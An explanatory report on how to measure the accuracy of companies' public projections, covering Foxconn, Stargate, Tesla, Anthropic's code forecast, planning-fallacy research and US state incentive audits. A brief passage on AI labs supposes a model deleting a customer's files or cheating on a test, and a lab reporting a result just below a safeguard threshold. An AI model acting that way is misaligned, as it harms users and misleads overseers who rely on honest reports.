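# How accurate technology companies' public projections have been, and how far to discount AI labs' claims

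## What counts as a projection, and how its accuracy is measured

Technology companies often say publicly how many people a factory will employ, how much they will spend on data centres, when a product will ship and what it will be able to do. Governments base tax breaks partly on these statements, and investors use them to decide which shares to buy. More and more people also plan around what AI labs expect their systems to do next. (AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.) Many of the statements include a number and a date, so anyone can later compare them with what happened and use the result to judge how much weight to give the next statement.

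The exact wording of a projection matters. In July 2017 the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Foxconn announced a $10 billion display factory in Wisconsin. Its statement, quoted in Shepardson (2017), *Apple Supplier Foxconn Will Build a $10 Billion Factory in Wisconsin*, promised 3,000 jobs "with the potential to grow" to 13,000. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told an audience in Washington that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it (transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

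Both statements are harder to check than they look. A checker has to decide whether Foxconn's number is 3,000 or 13,000, and whose code Amodei's dated prediction covers. Much of the work of judging a company's record is settling questions like these before looking up any outcome, and the answers can greatly change the result. A Foxconn plant with exactly 3,000 workers would have met the lower figure in full and 23 percent of the higher one.

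### Forecasts, pledges, guidance and aspirations

A projection is any public statement by a firm about a future quantity, date or capability. What counts as a miss depends on the kind of projection.

A forecast is a projection of what the speaker expects to happen. Amodei's remark about code is a forecast, since Anthropic does not control how most programmers work. A forecast misses if the event has not happened by the stated date. If the speaker attached a probability, a single miss proves little, because events with a 70 percent chance should not happen three times in ten.

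A pledge is a statement about what the speaker will do, such as hire, invest, build or publish. A firm misses its pledge if it does less than it said or does it later, whatever the reason. A slump in the price of display panels might excuse a manufacturer for hiring fewer people than it pledged, but the pledge still counts as missed.

Guidance is a figure for future revenue, profit or spending that a company gives to investors. It is the easiest kind of projection to score, because the company later publishes the real number in its accounts, and a miss is a result outside the stated range. Guidance overlaps a little with pledges, because planned spending is both a financial figure and a promise to act. In US securities law, the U.S. Code's *§ 78u–5* lists projections of revenue, earnings and capital expenditure separately from "the plans and objectives of management", and gives companies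 some protection from investor lawsuits over both. It also creates no duty to update a projection, so a company's silence about an old target is no evidence that it still expects to meet it.

Companies also announce aspirations, which they don't promise to meet. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 but added, "We may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Missing such a goal is still worth recording, separately from missed pledges. Some aspirations are too vague to record as met or missed. When OpenAI and its partners launched the Stargate data centre project, they said that it would "generate massive economic benefit for the entire world", and it is hard to imagine an outcome that would show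 whether they were right.

Statements tend to become more definite as other people repeat them. On the day of Foxconn's announcement, the governor of Wisconsin declared in a release (WisPolitics, *Gov. Walker*, 2017) that the campus "will create 13,000 new jobs". He left out Foxconn's figure of 3,000 and the word "potential". Anyone scoring a speaker's record therefore has to use the speaker's original wording rather than someone else's version of it.

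Whether a company believed its projection is also a separate question from how accurate the projection was. In December 2025, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc*, an investor lawsuit over Elon Musk's statements about Tesla's self-driving technology, including eight about when it would arrive. The judges treated at least four of the eight as opinions and found that the investors had not adequately alleged that Musk disbelieved them. In an earlier case about Tesla's production targets, a court held that securities laws "do not punish companies for failing to achieve targets", according to the law firm A&O Shearman. A company can therefore win every such case and still have a terrible record of accuracy.

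### The measures, on an invented record

This report mainly uses four measures. The delivered share is the amount delivered divided by the amount announced, summed over a set of projects. The hit rate is the fraction of separate projections that the speaker fully met by the stated date. The delay factor is the time an outcome actually took divided by the time announced for it, so 1 means on time and 2 means twice as long as announced. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur, and it applies only when the speaker gives probabilities.

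The first three can give very different results for the same facts. In this invented example, a company announces five factories on the same day, giving a number of jobs and an opening date for each. For simplicity, each factory hires all its workers on the day it opens. An auditor visits after six years, in month 72.

| Factory | Jobs announced | Jobs in month 72 | Announced opening | Actual opening | Delay factor | Fully met on time? |
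|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 9,500 | month 40 | month 50 | 1.25 | no |
| B | 2,000 | 1,800 | month 24 | month 36 | 1.5 | no |
| C | 1,000 | 1,000 | month 20 | month 30 | 1.5 | no |
| D | 500 | 500 | month 12 | month 12 | 1.0 | yes |
| E | 500 | 0 | month 24 | never | none | no |
| Total | 14,000 | 12,800 | | | | 1 of 5 |

The hit rate is 20 percent, which suggests that the company's projections are unreliable. The delivered share is 12,800 divided by 14,000, or 91 percent, which suggests that the company mostly keeps its word. Both figures are correct. They differ because the hit rate counts every factory equally and gives no credit for coming close, while the delivered share depends mainly on factory A, which accounts for most of the jobs. If A never opened and the much smaller factory E opened on time and fully staffed, the hit rate would double to 40 percent and the delivered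 share would fall to 27 percent.

The date of the audit matters as much as the choice of measure. All five factories should have been open by month 40, but only B, C and D were running, with 3,300 jobs between them, and the delivered share was 24 percent. Two and a half years later it was about nine tenths, so two people describing the same promise at different dates could truthfully report very different results.

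The hit rate also depends on the threshold chosen for a "hit". PBS Wisconsin reported that after Wisconsin renegotiated its deal with Foxconn, the company could qualify for a year's tax credits with 80 percent of the agreed jobs. Applying that threshold to the invented factories, and ignoring their opening dates, raises the hit rate from one in five to four in five.

Judging a forecaster's calibration requires knowing the probabilities they stated. If they are well calibrated, about seven in ten of the events they give a 70 percent chance will happen. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review by the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, gives the example of a forecaster who is right half the time, which is good calibration if they claimed 50 percent confidence and poor calibration if they claimed 90. Most of the long-range forecasts the review examined used words like "possibly"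 or "likely" instead of numbers.

Companies that write "we expect" don't define the odds they mean, so the phrase tells readers less than it seems to. In 1951 a group of senior US intelligence officials agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. He reports in *Words of Estimative Probability* that their answers ranged from about 20 percent to 80 percent, even though they had worked on the text together. Kent then drew up a table that defined "probable" as roughly 75 percent, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" as 93 percent, give or take 6.

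At the same event, Amodei put "maybe 70 or 80 percent confidence" on a different claim, that within two to perhaps four years models would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields and do anything a person can do on a computer. A percentage is more useful than "likely", but one forecast is not enough to judge calibration.

With enough events, a common summary of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)² over all forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent gets exactly 0.25. Even a good score can overstate a forecaster's skill. Open Philanthropy points out that a person who predicts heads with 50 percent confidence on every coin toss will look very well calibrated. The fair comparison is with what a naive method, such as extending the past trend in a straight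 line, would have scored on the same questions.

### Vague wording

Some of the old forecasts that Open Philanthropy compares are easier to check than others. A 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide would be 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked by looking up the figure. A 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would arrive between 1972 and 1988 can't be judged without first deciding what "reliable" means. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if the data are missing. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would pass a million inhabitants by 2000, but the two sources that later researchers found for checking it had no figures for 2000, so the researchers had to guess.

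Amodei's forecast has both problems. "The code" could mean all the code in the world, the code at Anthropic, or the code of some teams there. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, adds another ambiguity: whether to count only the lines that programmers merge into a shared code base, or also every throwaway script that someone ran once. The broader count gives AI a larger share and is much harder to measure. Fortune (2026) judged the forecast favourably for Anthropic's own code and unfavourably for code in general. It also gave the deadline as six to nine months, when Amodei had said three to six.

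A sensible way to score a vague projection is to list its reasonable readings before looking at the outcome. The vagueness does no harm if every reading gives the same result. If the results differ, the scorer should record the result for each reading.

### Moved definitions

Sometimes a projection's wording is clear at first and changes later. In *Announcing The Stargate Project* (January 2025), OpenAI wrote that the new venture "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years". In *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (July 2025), it described the commitment as investing that sum in 10 gigawatts of infrastructure, and counted over 5 gigawatts as "under development". Data centres are usually sized by the electrical power they draw, and a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI (September 2025) then described itself as ahead of schedule to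 "secure" the full commitment by the end of the year. In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), it recalled the original promise as "securing" 10 gigawatts by 2029 and announced that it had already passed that figure.

The verb had changed from "investing" to "securing," which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) explained meant signing contracts. *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, put operating capacity that same month at 0.6 gigawatts, at a site in Abilene, Texas, with six more US sites under construction. Measured against the 10-gigawatt figure, the share delivered in April 2026 was above 100 percent if signed contracts are counted and about 6 percent if only operating capacity is counted.

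A signed contract is a real step, but it comes years before a working building, so contracted power and active power shouldn't be confused. CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity for AI, avoids this by publishing both. In its *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), managers reported about 590 megawatts of active power and 2.9 gigawatts of contracted power, a ratio of one to five. By the second quarter of 2026, according to The Energy Mag, the figures were 1.5 and about 3.7 gigawatts, or two to five.

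Job counts similarly depend on which jobs are included. OpenAI's July 2025 estimate of over 100,000 jobs includes permanent staff, short-term construction workers and indirect jobs at suppliers and local services. An auditor who counts only permanent staff will find far fewer jobs, but that would not show that the estimate was false.

Projections about capabilities are even harder to assess, because the lab that sets the goal often also defines it and measures whether it was met. When OpenAI announced its research intern goal in 2025, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted a system that could handle end-to-end work packages and reliably propose follow-on experiments. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) declared the goal met "according to our measurements" and defined an intern as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction". These descriptions may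 be equivalent, but without a test set in 2025, an outsider cannot really tell.

Companies also revise their targets. Foxconn's contract with Wisconsin began at 13,000 jobs, and WPR's *New State Deal With Foxconn Shrinks Tax Breaks From Billions To $80M* reports the renegotiated figure as 1,454 by 2024. A workforce of 1,454 would fully meet the revised target but only 11 percent of the original. Forecasters should change a number when they learn something new, but a revision comes later, when there is less left to predict. It is therefore cleaner to score the original and each revision as separate projections, with a shorter horizon for each revision. Only the original's score shows how far off a listener would have been in believing the company at the outset.

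### Censored cases

A censored case is a projection whose outcome isn't known yet because the deadline or event is still ahead. Stargate's 10 gigawatts are due in 2029, so the 6 percent figure from April 2026 measures progress and can't be counted as a miss. Long-range forecasts have this problem almost by definition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected expert predictions with horizons of up to 25 years. Open Philanthropy notes that when he published the results in 2005, only a few of the 10-year predictions and none of the 25-year ones had come due.

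Leaving out the open cases biases the result, in a direction that depends on the measure. A forecast that something will happen "by 2029" can come true early but usually can't fail until 2029 is over, so counting only the settled cases before then makes the hit rate too high. Average delay factors come out too low, because only finished projects have a delay factor and the slowest are missing. In the invented table, the average of 1.31 covers the four factories that opened and excludes factory E. One partial fix is to record a minimum. A project due in 24 months and unfinished after 60 has a delay factor of at least 2.5. Another is to use the median instead of the average. With E ranked as the slowest of the five factories, the median delay factor is 1.5.

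### One speaker, many statements

In 2017 Tesla aimed to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year. Investors later sued over fifteen public statements about that goal, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon in *Murphy et al. v. Precision Castparts Corp. et al* (2021). Counting these as fifteen separate misses would be a mistake, because they all depended on the outcome of the same factory ramp-up.

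The same goes, less obviously, for an executive who says every January that a product will arrive within the year. Each statement has its own deadline, so each is a forecast that can fail. But if the executive misjudges the same technical obstacle each time, five failures are weaker evidence of how often companies in general miss than failures by five unrelated companies, and should count as closer to one observation than to five. The repeated forecasts do show whether the executive learns from being wrong. A hit rate based on a few executives who make many forecasts mostly measures how accurate those executives are.

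### Reference classes and base rates

Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks. The customer could study the plans to judge whether that is realistic. Or, without knowing anything about construction, they could phone the last twenty people to whom this builder promised six weeks. Four of them got their kitchens on time, and the median job took nine weeks. Those twenty kitchens are a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one that their results can be used to predict it. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class, here 20 percent for finishing on time. The typical delay factor is the median time taken divided by the time promised, here 1.5.

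Choosing the class is difficult. If this kitchen involves moving a gas pipe and only three of the twenty did, those three are the closest match but far too few to rely on. Every kitchen in the city would make a large sample, but many of those jobs would have little in common with this one. No formula determines how to balance similarity against sample size. A forecast like Amodei's could be grouped with chief executives' statements about their own products, experts' predictions about AI, or the few years of forecasts from AI labs alone, and each class may suggest a different starting point. Moving from that starting point to a discount, the change a listener makes to the stated figure, takes further judgment.

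Many of Open Philanthropy's staff know that it is often best to start from a base rate when one is available. But according to the foundation's review, its forecasts rarely have clear base-rate data behind them, and some are about events that have never happened before.

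## Why announced figures tend to miss

Suppose a factory opens a year late. Its managers may have sincerely expected to open on time, or they may have known better and given the earlier date to win a subsidy. Or they may have guessed honestly and won the subsidy because their guess happened to be the most optimistic of several. The delay looks the same from outside, but the explanation affects which figures are likely to miss, by how much, and whether a penalty would help.

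### The planning fallacy

Optimism bias is a sincere tendency to expect better results than the record supports. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named one form of it the planning fallacy and traced it to the information that planners use. People tend to think through the particular project's steps and likely obstacles, and neglect how long similar projects took. Psychologists now call this the inside view. Taking the outside view means checking similar projects, for example by phoning a builder's last twenty customers to ask how long their jobs took.

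The inside view can mislead even a planner who judges every step correctly. If a project has ten independent steps and each has a 95 percent chance of going smoothly, the chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. That leaves about a 40 percent chance of at least one delay, and people are bad at judging how small risks add up. Adding a margin for delays rarely helps enough, because planners start from the original date and don't move far from it. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that the error is common even when planners are penalized for it.

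In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would submit it. They also asked for the dates if everything went as well, or as poorly, as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded the actual submission dates for comparison.

| Prediction | Average days predicted | Students who finished by then |
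|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, about 1.6 times their best estimate. That average excludes four who still hadn't submitted two semesters later, so the true average is higher. More than half missed even their worst-case date.

Still, students who predicted later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77. Someone who knew the usual delay could have corrected the predictions instead of ignoring them.

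To test whether the students had been trying to impress the interviewer, the researchers ran a second experiment on everyday tasks and told some participants in advance that they would check the predictions. This made no difference. Participants were on average 74 percent certain of finishing their academic tasks on time, but finished 37 percent of them on time. In a third experiment, students thought aloud while predicting, and only 7 percent of their thoughts concerned past experience. In a fourth, the bias disappeared when participants had to connect their past experience to the prediction. People who predicted someone else's finishing time guessed too late, so anyone discounting another person's dates may discount them too much.

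A student's essay is very different from a company's factory, and a company has more people who could spot an over-optimistic estimate. But working in groups may make people more over-optimistic. *Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005) describes later studies by Buehler and others in which hundreds of business students were even more over-optimistic in groups than alone. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells an example from Kahneman's own experience. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel estimated that it needed another 18 to 30 months. When asked about comparable teams, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he wrote down his own estimate. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

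Optimism bias should lead people to predict dates that are too early, costs that are too low and benefits that are too high, even in private forecasts that nobody will use to make a decision.

### Strategic misrepresentation

Strategic misrepresentation means deliberately giving an unrealistic figure to win approval, money or attention. It skews figures in the same direction as optimism does, but the errors are likely to appear mainly where someone else's decision depends on the figure. A company that does this is also likely to have a more realistic number in its files.

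Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford and in Copenhagen, is the best-known advocate of this explanation. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) found that 86 percent of 258 transport projects cost more than estimated when the decision to build was made. They argued that honest errors would fall on both sides of the actual cost and that forecasters would learn from them, but the estimates had not improved over 70 years. They concluded that lying was the best explanation, though they conceded that they had no final proof.

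Interviews provide more direct evidence. Planners, engineers and economists told the transport scholar Martin Wachs that they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why cost estimates always came out too low. The engineer replied that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

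In 1987 the directors of Eurotunnel, the private company behind the Channel Tunnel, told investors in its prospectus that 10 percent would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. The tunnel cost twice the forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call this deception, because the company presented a best case as if it were the expected one. But it's impossible to tell from the prospectus whether the directors believed their estimate.

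When Kahneman and Dan Lovallo published an article on optimism in *Harvard Business Review* in 2003, Flyvbjerg objected that it underrated deliberate distortion. Kahneman then interviewed officials who plan infrastructure around New York, and the two men agreed that both optimism and distortion matter. Flyvbjerg later proposed that any bias in small projects that top managers ignore comes mainly from sincere errors such as optimism, while bias in big, strategically important projects that they watch closely comes mainly from politics, with sincere bias probably present as well. This is plausible, but the interviews only establish that people sometimes lie about big projects, not how much of the total error is due to lying.

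Two of Flyvbjerg's critics, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, called his findings "akin to being fake news" in a paper covered in TransportXtra's *Academics clash over causes of transport project cost rises*. They wrote that no evidence at all supports delusion and deception as the main explanations for cost overruns, which they blame on changes in scope and the complexity of large projects. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era*, added that the data behind the planning-fallacy account don't stand up to close scrutiny. In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018), Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues answered that planners know scope tends to grow and should allow for it. They also cited interviews, including one with a planner who said that planners often know the real costs but find it difficult to tell the politicians, so the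 claim that there is no evidence at all is clearly too strong.

The argument from 70 years without learning is weaker than it looks. Kahneman and Lovallo doubted that experts reliably learn from their own or other people's mistakes, and the curriculum team shows why. The study also had the year of decision for only 111 projects, which were very different from each other, so its failure to find a trend doesn't prove that there was none. As for technology companies, Flyvbjerg and his co-authors wrote in 2002 that nobody knew whether private projects did better or worse than public ones.

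A newer study, *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024), followed Swedish transport projects from their first appearance in the national plan and found that estimates rose mostly before the final go-ahead and only about 7 percent after it. Eliasson, who also works for the Swedish Transport Administration, blames early commitment instead. Governments rarely cancel a project once it is in the plan, however much the estimate grows. This gives the people who would benefit a good reason to start with a low figure, so Flyvbjerg's explanation could also be right.

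Flyvbjerg's claim that honest errors would fall evenly on both sides of the actual result has a more basic problem. It holds for all the estimates people make, but researchers can only compare estimates with results for the projects that someone chose to build.

### Selection

Suppose a town wants a data centre and asks three companies how soon they could finish one. Any of them would need 18 months. Each makes an honest, independent estimate that is equally likely to be 12, 18 or 24 months, so the estimates are right on average. The town picks the company with the earliest date.

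The chance that at least one company says 12 months is 19 in 27. The chance that the earliest date is 18 months is 7 in 27, and in the remaining 1 case in 27 all three say 24. On average, the winning date is

(19 × 12 + 7 × 18 + 1 × 24) / 27 = 14 months.

The data centre takes 18 months, so the town should expect to wait four months longer than the winner promised, although nobody lied and the companies as a group had no optimism bias. More competition shortens the winning promise and so lengthens the expected overrun. With ten bidders, the average winning promise falls to about 12.1 months and the overrun grows to about 5.9.

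News coverage can have the same effect. If ten executives give honest dates for a new technology and reporters write about the earliest, the public hears something close to the 12-month answer.

*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) proved that some bias of this kind must arise whenever uncertain estimates influence which projects go ahead. The paper also simulated the bias with 461 candidate projects for Sweden's transport plan, adding random errors to their costs and benefits and then choosing the 100 that looked best. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30 percent, the estimates for the chosen projects were about 15 percent too favourable on average. Demanding a better ratio of benefits to costs makes this bias larger, because a project then needs a more favourable error to qualify. The chosen projects were still far better than a random selection,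 so it remains sensible to pick the one that looks best, as long as the buyer expects it to fall short of its estimates.

Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that deliberate deception happens but argue that overruns alone can't prove it. Selection can't explain everything either. The thesis students were late even though nobody had chosen them for their predictions. An executive's misses in the same direction year after year also need another explanation, since random errors would sometimes go the other way.

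### Cheap talk

None of this shows how much to believe a speaker who knows more than the listener and wants them to think well of a product. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this problem. An informed speaker sends a message, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call such messages cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by sending them and the listener can't verify them.

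For example, suppose a product's quality is somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows it. Customers want to estimate it correctly, but the company wants their estimate to be 10 points too high. If customers believed its figures, a company with a product worth 50 would announce 60. Customers who knew this would subtract 10, so the company would announce 70. Each side would keep adjusting to the other, so customers couldn't keep believing exact figures.

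A vaguer message can still tell customers a little. Suppose a product's value lies between 0 and 100, and the company only says "decent" or "excellent". Customers take "decent" to mean below 30 and "excellent" to mean above it, so they guess the middle of each range, 15 or 65. A company whose product is worth exactly 30 would like them to believe 40, which is 25 points from either guess, so it has no reason to prefer one word to the other. It prefers "decent" if the product is worth less than 30 and "excellent" if it is worth more, so it uses the words honestly.

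How much the message reveals depends on how far the two sides' interests differ. If the company wants customers to overestimate a product by b points, the dividing line in this example falls at 50 − 2b. At b = 25 the line reaches zero, so the company would call every product "excellent" and listeners should ignore the message. Crawford and Sobel showed more generally that the speaker reveals only a range, and that under further assumptions the listener does better in the most informative equilibrium as the two sides' interests become more similar. A company has little reason to exaggerate in either direction when it describes a bug to its own engineers, but plenty when it describes its next product to investors.

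In this model, exaggeration misleads only people who take it literally. Listeners who understand the company's interest end up with less information, but they aren't fooled on average.

Claims that others can verify work differently. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes an older family of models in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie, so listeners can draw conclusions from what they leave out. If a data centre company announces only its contracted power, while its rivals also publish how much capacity is running, its investors can reasonably suspect that it has little running.

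### What the law punishes

Legal liability makes some misleading projections riskier to publish, but US securities law limits that risk through a safe harbour for forward-looking statements. It protects companies in either of two main ways. A company can label the statement as forward-looking and attach meaningful warnings about what could make the result different. Even without warnings, investors lose unless they prove that the speaker actually knew the projection was false or misleading. The safe harbour doesn't cover private companies or statements made in an initial public offering, although ordinary fraud law still applies to both.

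This law is almost useless against optimism bias because it applies only to executives who know their forecasts are false. An executive who sincerely believes in an absurd date has little to fear, as the failed lawsuit over Elon Musk's self-driving forecasts suggests. The law may deter some outright lies, if an internal document could later show that the executive knew the forecast was false.

Courts also dismiss legal claims over puffery, meaning praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable investor would rely on it. The "massive economic benefit for the entire world" that Stargate's partners promised would probably count. As a result, the vaguest boasts carry the least legal risk. A specific statement about the present, such as how many gigawatts of computing capacity a company has running today, gets neither protection, so it deserves more trust.

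Forecasters can also be sued. Flyvbjerg and colleagues list several lawsuits in Australia and the United States over misleading transport forecasts, which they say shocked the profession. A forecaster who fears such a lawsuit has a reason to predict less traffic.

### Reasons to promise too little

Some speakers benefit from promising less than they expect to deliver. A chief executive who privately expects revenue of $10.2 billion may announce $10 billion in order to be praised for beating it. This habit appears in the record of company guidance. A contractor who is fined for each day of delay will add weeks to the schedule. Eliasson mentions an Italian study in which public authorities overestimated what their projects would need, perhaps because they feared overruns. An AI lab whose rules require expensive safeguards above some level of capability has a reason to report a test result just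 below that level.

Companies therefore don't always exaggerate, and a listener has to ask which error would help this speaker with this audience. A statement that seems to hurt the speaker deserves extra weight. US courts apply the same idea when they admit some second-hand testimony because the original statement was so contrary to the speaker's interest that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

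AI labs' warnings about their own products are hard to interpret because they could either hurt or help the lab. If a lab announces that its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the warning could bring regulation, lawsuits and nervous customers. It could also be advertising, since a dangerous model is presumably a powerful one, and investors put money into powerful models. The warning might even help to win rules that only large labs can afford to follow.

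A lab's warning that a model has some ability is stronger evidence the less often the lab would give it if it were false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the model has the ability, and the lab would issue the warning in 90 percent of the cases where it does. If false warnings would hurt the lab so much that it would issue one in only 10 percent of the cases where the model lacks the ability, hearing the warning should raise the listener's estimate to 69 percent. If the warning is such good advertising that the lab would issue it 90 percent of the time either way, the estimate should stay at 20 percent.

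The lab's behaviour and the content of its warning give some clues about which reading is closer to the truth. Delaying a release costs money, so a delay makes the first reading more likely, unless the model wasn't ready anyway. A lab gives up very little by warning about technology ten years away. If a lab reports that its model deleted a customer's files or cheated on a test, it is hard to see much advertising in that. "Our model may be too capable" is much closer to a boast, so a listener should discount the claim about capability.

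The warning can also be sincere and still too strong. People who expect AI to become extremely powerful are probably more likely to found or join an AI lab. If so, labs' sincere opinions come from a selected group, just as the winning bid did, and agreement among several labs is weaker evidence than it seems. But lab staff have used models that the public hasn't seen, and may know more.

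## Announced jobs and investment: audits and individual cases

Many US states pay companies to build factories and offices, and tie part of the money to the number of people hired. To calculate the payments, the states record what each company pledged and what it delivered. Outsiders can therefore check hundreds of job and investment pledges, which they can do for few other kinds of corporate pledge. Most of the companies are manufacturers or run warehouses or back offices, but some are technology firms.

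### Virginia

The most thorough check comes from Virginia's legislative auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC). Its *Economic Development Incentives 2025* (2025) compares results with goals for 1,353 completed grant projects. Projects met their investment goals 63 percent of the time, their average wage goals 41 percent of the time and their job goals 28 percent of the time. A project counts as completed once its time limit has passed, even if the company cancelled it, and a project with grants from two programmes is counted twice.

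Some reasons for the gap between investment and jobs would apply anywhere. A company has to put up the building and buy the machines before it can hire people to run them. If demand then falls short, it will already have met its investment pledge but will miss its jobs pledge. Cost overruns also count towards the investment pledge, so a factory budgeted at $100 million that ends up costing $120 million beats its goal by 20 percent. Inflation also raises spending without adding workers.

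But most of the gap in Virginia between meeting investment goals and meeting jobs goals comes from one programme. The Virginia Jobs Investment Program, which pays part of the cost of recruiting and training workers, accounts for more than half of the projects with a jobs goal. Among its job-creation projects, 78 percent met the investment goal and 26 percent met the jobs goal. Recomputing the totals from the other programmes' rates gives about 41 percent for investment and 31 percent for jobs.

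The programme's payment rules probably explain a lot of this. According to JLARC's *Workforce & Industry Incentives* (2025), the most a company can receive is a set amount per job multiplied by the number of jobs it expects to create, and the state pays only for jobs that people have held for at least 90 days. At $800 a job, a company that pledges 100 jobs and hires 60 people gets $48,000. A company that pledges 60 and hires 100 also gets $48,000, because its pledge limits the payment to 60 jobs. A company can therefore lose money by pledging too few jobs but not by pledging too many. Investment only has to meet a minimum, $100,000 for smaller businesses and $1 million for larger ones, so companies have less reason to exaggerate it.

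Hit rates and delivered shares tell rather different stories about the same programmes:

| Programme or project | Met jobs goal | Met investment goal | Jobs delivered | Investment delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia Jobs Investment Program (job creation) | 26% | 78% | 53%* | 88%* |
| Commonwealth's Development Opportunity Fund | 23% | 38% | 52% | 83% |
| Agriculture and Forestry Industries Development | 34% | 45% | 42% | 63% |
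| Tobacco Region Opportunity Fund | 34% | 39% | 22% | 29% |
| Amazon Web Services (one project) | 100% | 100% | 112% | 135% |

*Delivered shares are for the whole programme, including its retraining grants.

In the Development Opportunity Fund, fewer than four in ten projects met their investment goals, but a few exceeded theirs by so much that all the projects together delivered 83 percent of the promised investment. In the Tobacco Region Opportunity Fund, a third of projects met their jobs goals, but all the projects together delivered only 22 percent of the promised jobs, so projects with larger pledges must have done worse than those with smaller ones.

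Programmes also differ in what they require and when they pay. All 24 projects in a grant scheme for users of Virginia's ports met their goals, while none of the three in the Virginia Economic Development Incentive Grant did. Several of the custom grants cover a single company, so their success rates can only be 0 or 100 percent.

JLARC's two publications conflict on the Jobs Investment Program. In June 2025 the auditor wrote that the program's projects had collectively met their job creation goals, but in November it put the share of jobs delivered at 53 percent. The periods covered differ by only a year, so JLARC probably used different definitions of a goal or different sets of projects. Without an explanation for the difference, the 53 percent figure warrants some caution.

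The audit also provides little evidence about the biggest pledges. Amazon must create at least 37,850 jobs at its second headquarters in Arlington to collect its full $750 million grant, and payments can run until 2043. By comparison, all the completed projects together created about 59,300 jobs. The headquarters' final result is not yet known, and it could greatly change the share of promised jobs delivered in Virginia.

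### North Carolina

North Carolina's two main grant programmes also pay only after companies hire. WRAL News' *Under two governors, incentive programs miss the mark on hiring* covers the grants announced from 2009 to 2016. Companies had pledged about 81,800 jobs and reported creating about 42,600, or 52 percent. About 37 percent of the projects had created no jobs.

The share was about 60 percent for grants under Governor Beverly Perdue, a Democrat, and 44 percent under Pat McCrory, the Republican who followed her. That comparison is unfair to McCrory because more of the later projects still had time to hire. The state had paid out only about $200 million of the nearly $900 million it had announced, which officials took as a sign that the system worked. The system protects the budget but does little to discourage inflated pledges. Nate Jensen, a professor of government at the University of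 Texas, told WRAL that companies face no penalty for announcing jobs they never create.

The John Locke Foundation, a conservative think tank that would rather see lower taxes for all businesses, reported a much worse figure for the larger of the two programmes, the Job Development Investment Grant: a failure rate of 82 percent. The state had awarded 449 of these grants since 2003, of which 177 were still active, companies had completed 50, and 222 had ended early. The foundation divided the 222 by the 272 that were no longer active.

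This overstates how many grants will fail in the end, because a grant can fail in any year but can succeed only when its term is over. The North Carolina Department of Commerce's *Economic Development Grant Report* (2024) puts the average term at more than ten years. Suppose a state awards 20 grants every year. Ten of each year's grants fail after four years and the other ten succeed after twelve, so the true failure rate is 50 percent. By year 22, grants from the first 19 years have had time to fail, but only those from the first 11 years have had time to succeed. An auditor would count 190 failures and 110 successes, and report a failure rate of 63 percent.

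The bias gets worse if the state awards more grants each year, as North Carolina did. The state has also created grants with terms of up to 20 and 40 years for very large projects, according to the North Carolina Department of Commerce's *Job Development Investment Grant 2025 Annual Report*. If every active grant succeeds, the final failure rate for the 449 grants will be 49 percent, and if all of them fail, it will be 89 percent. Even the lower figure is high, so the foundation's criticism doesn't depend on the bias.

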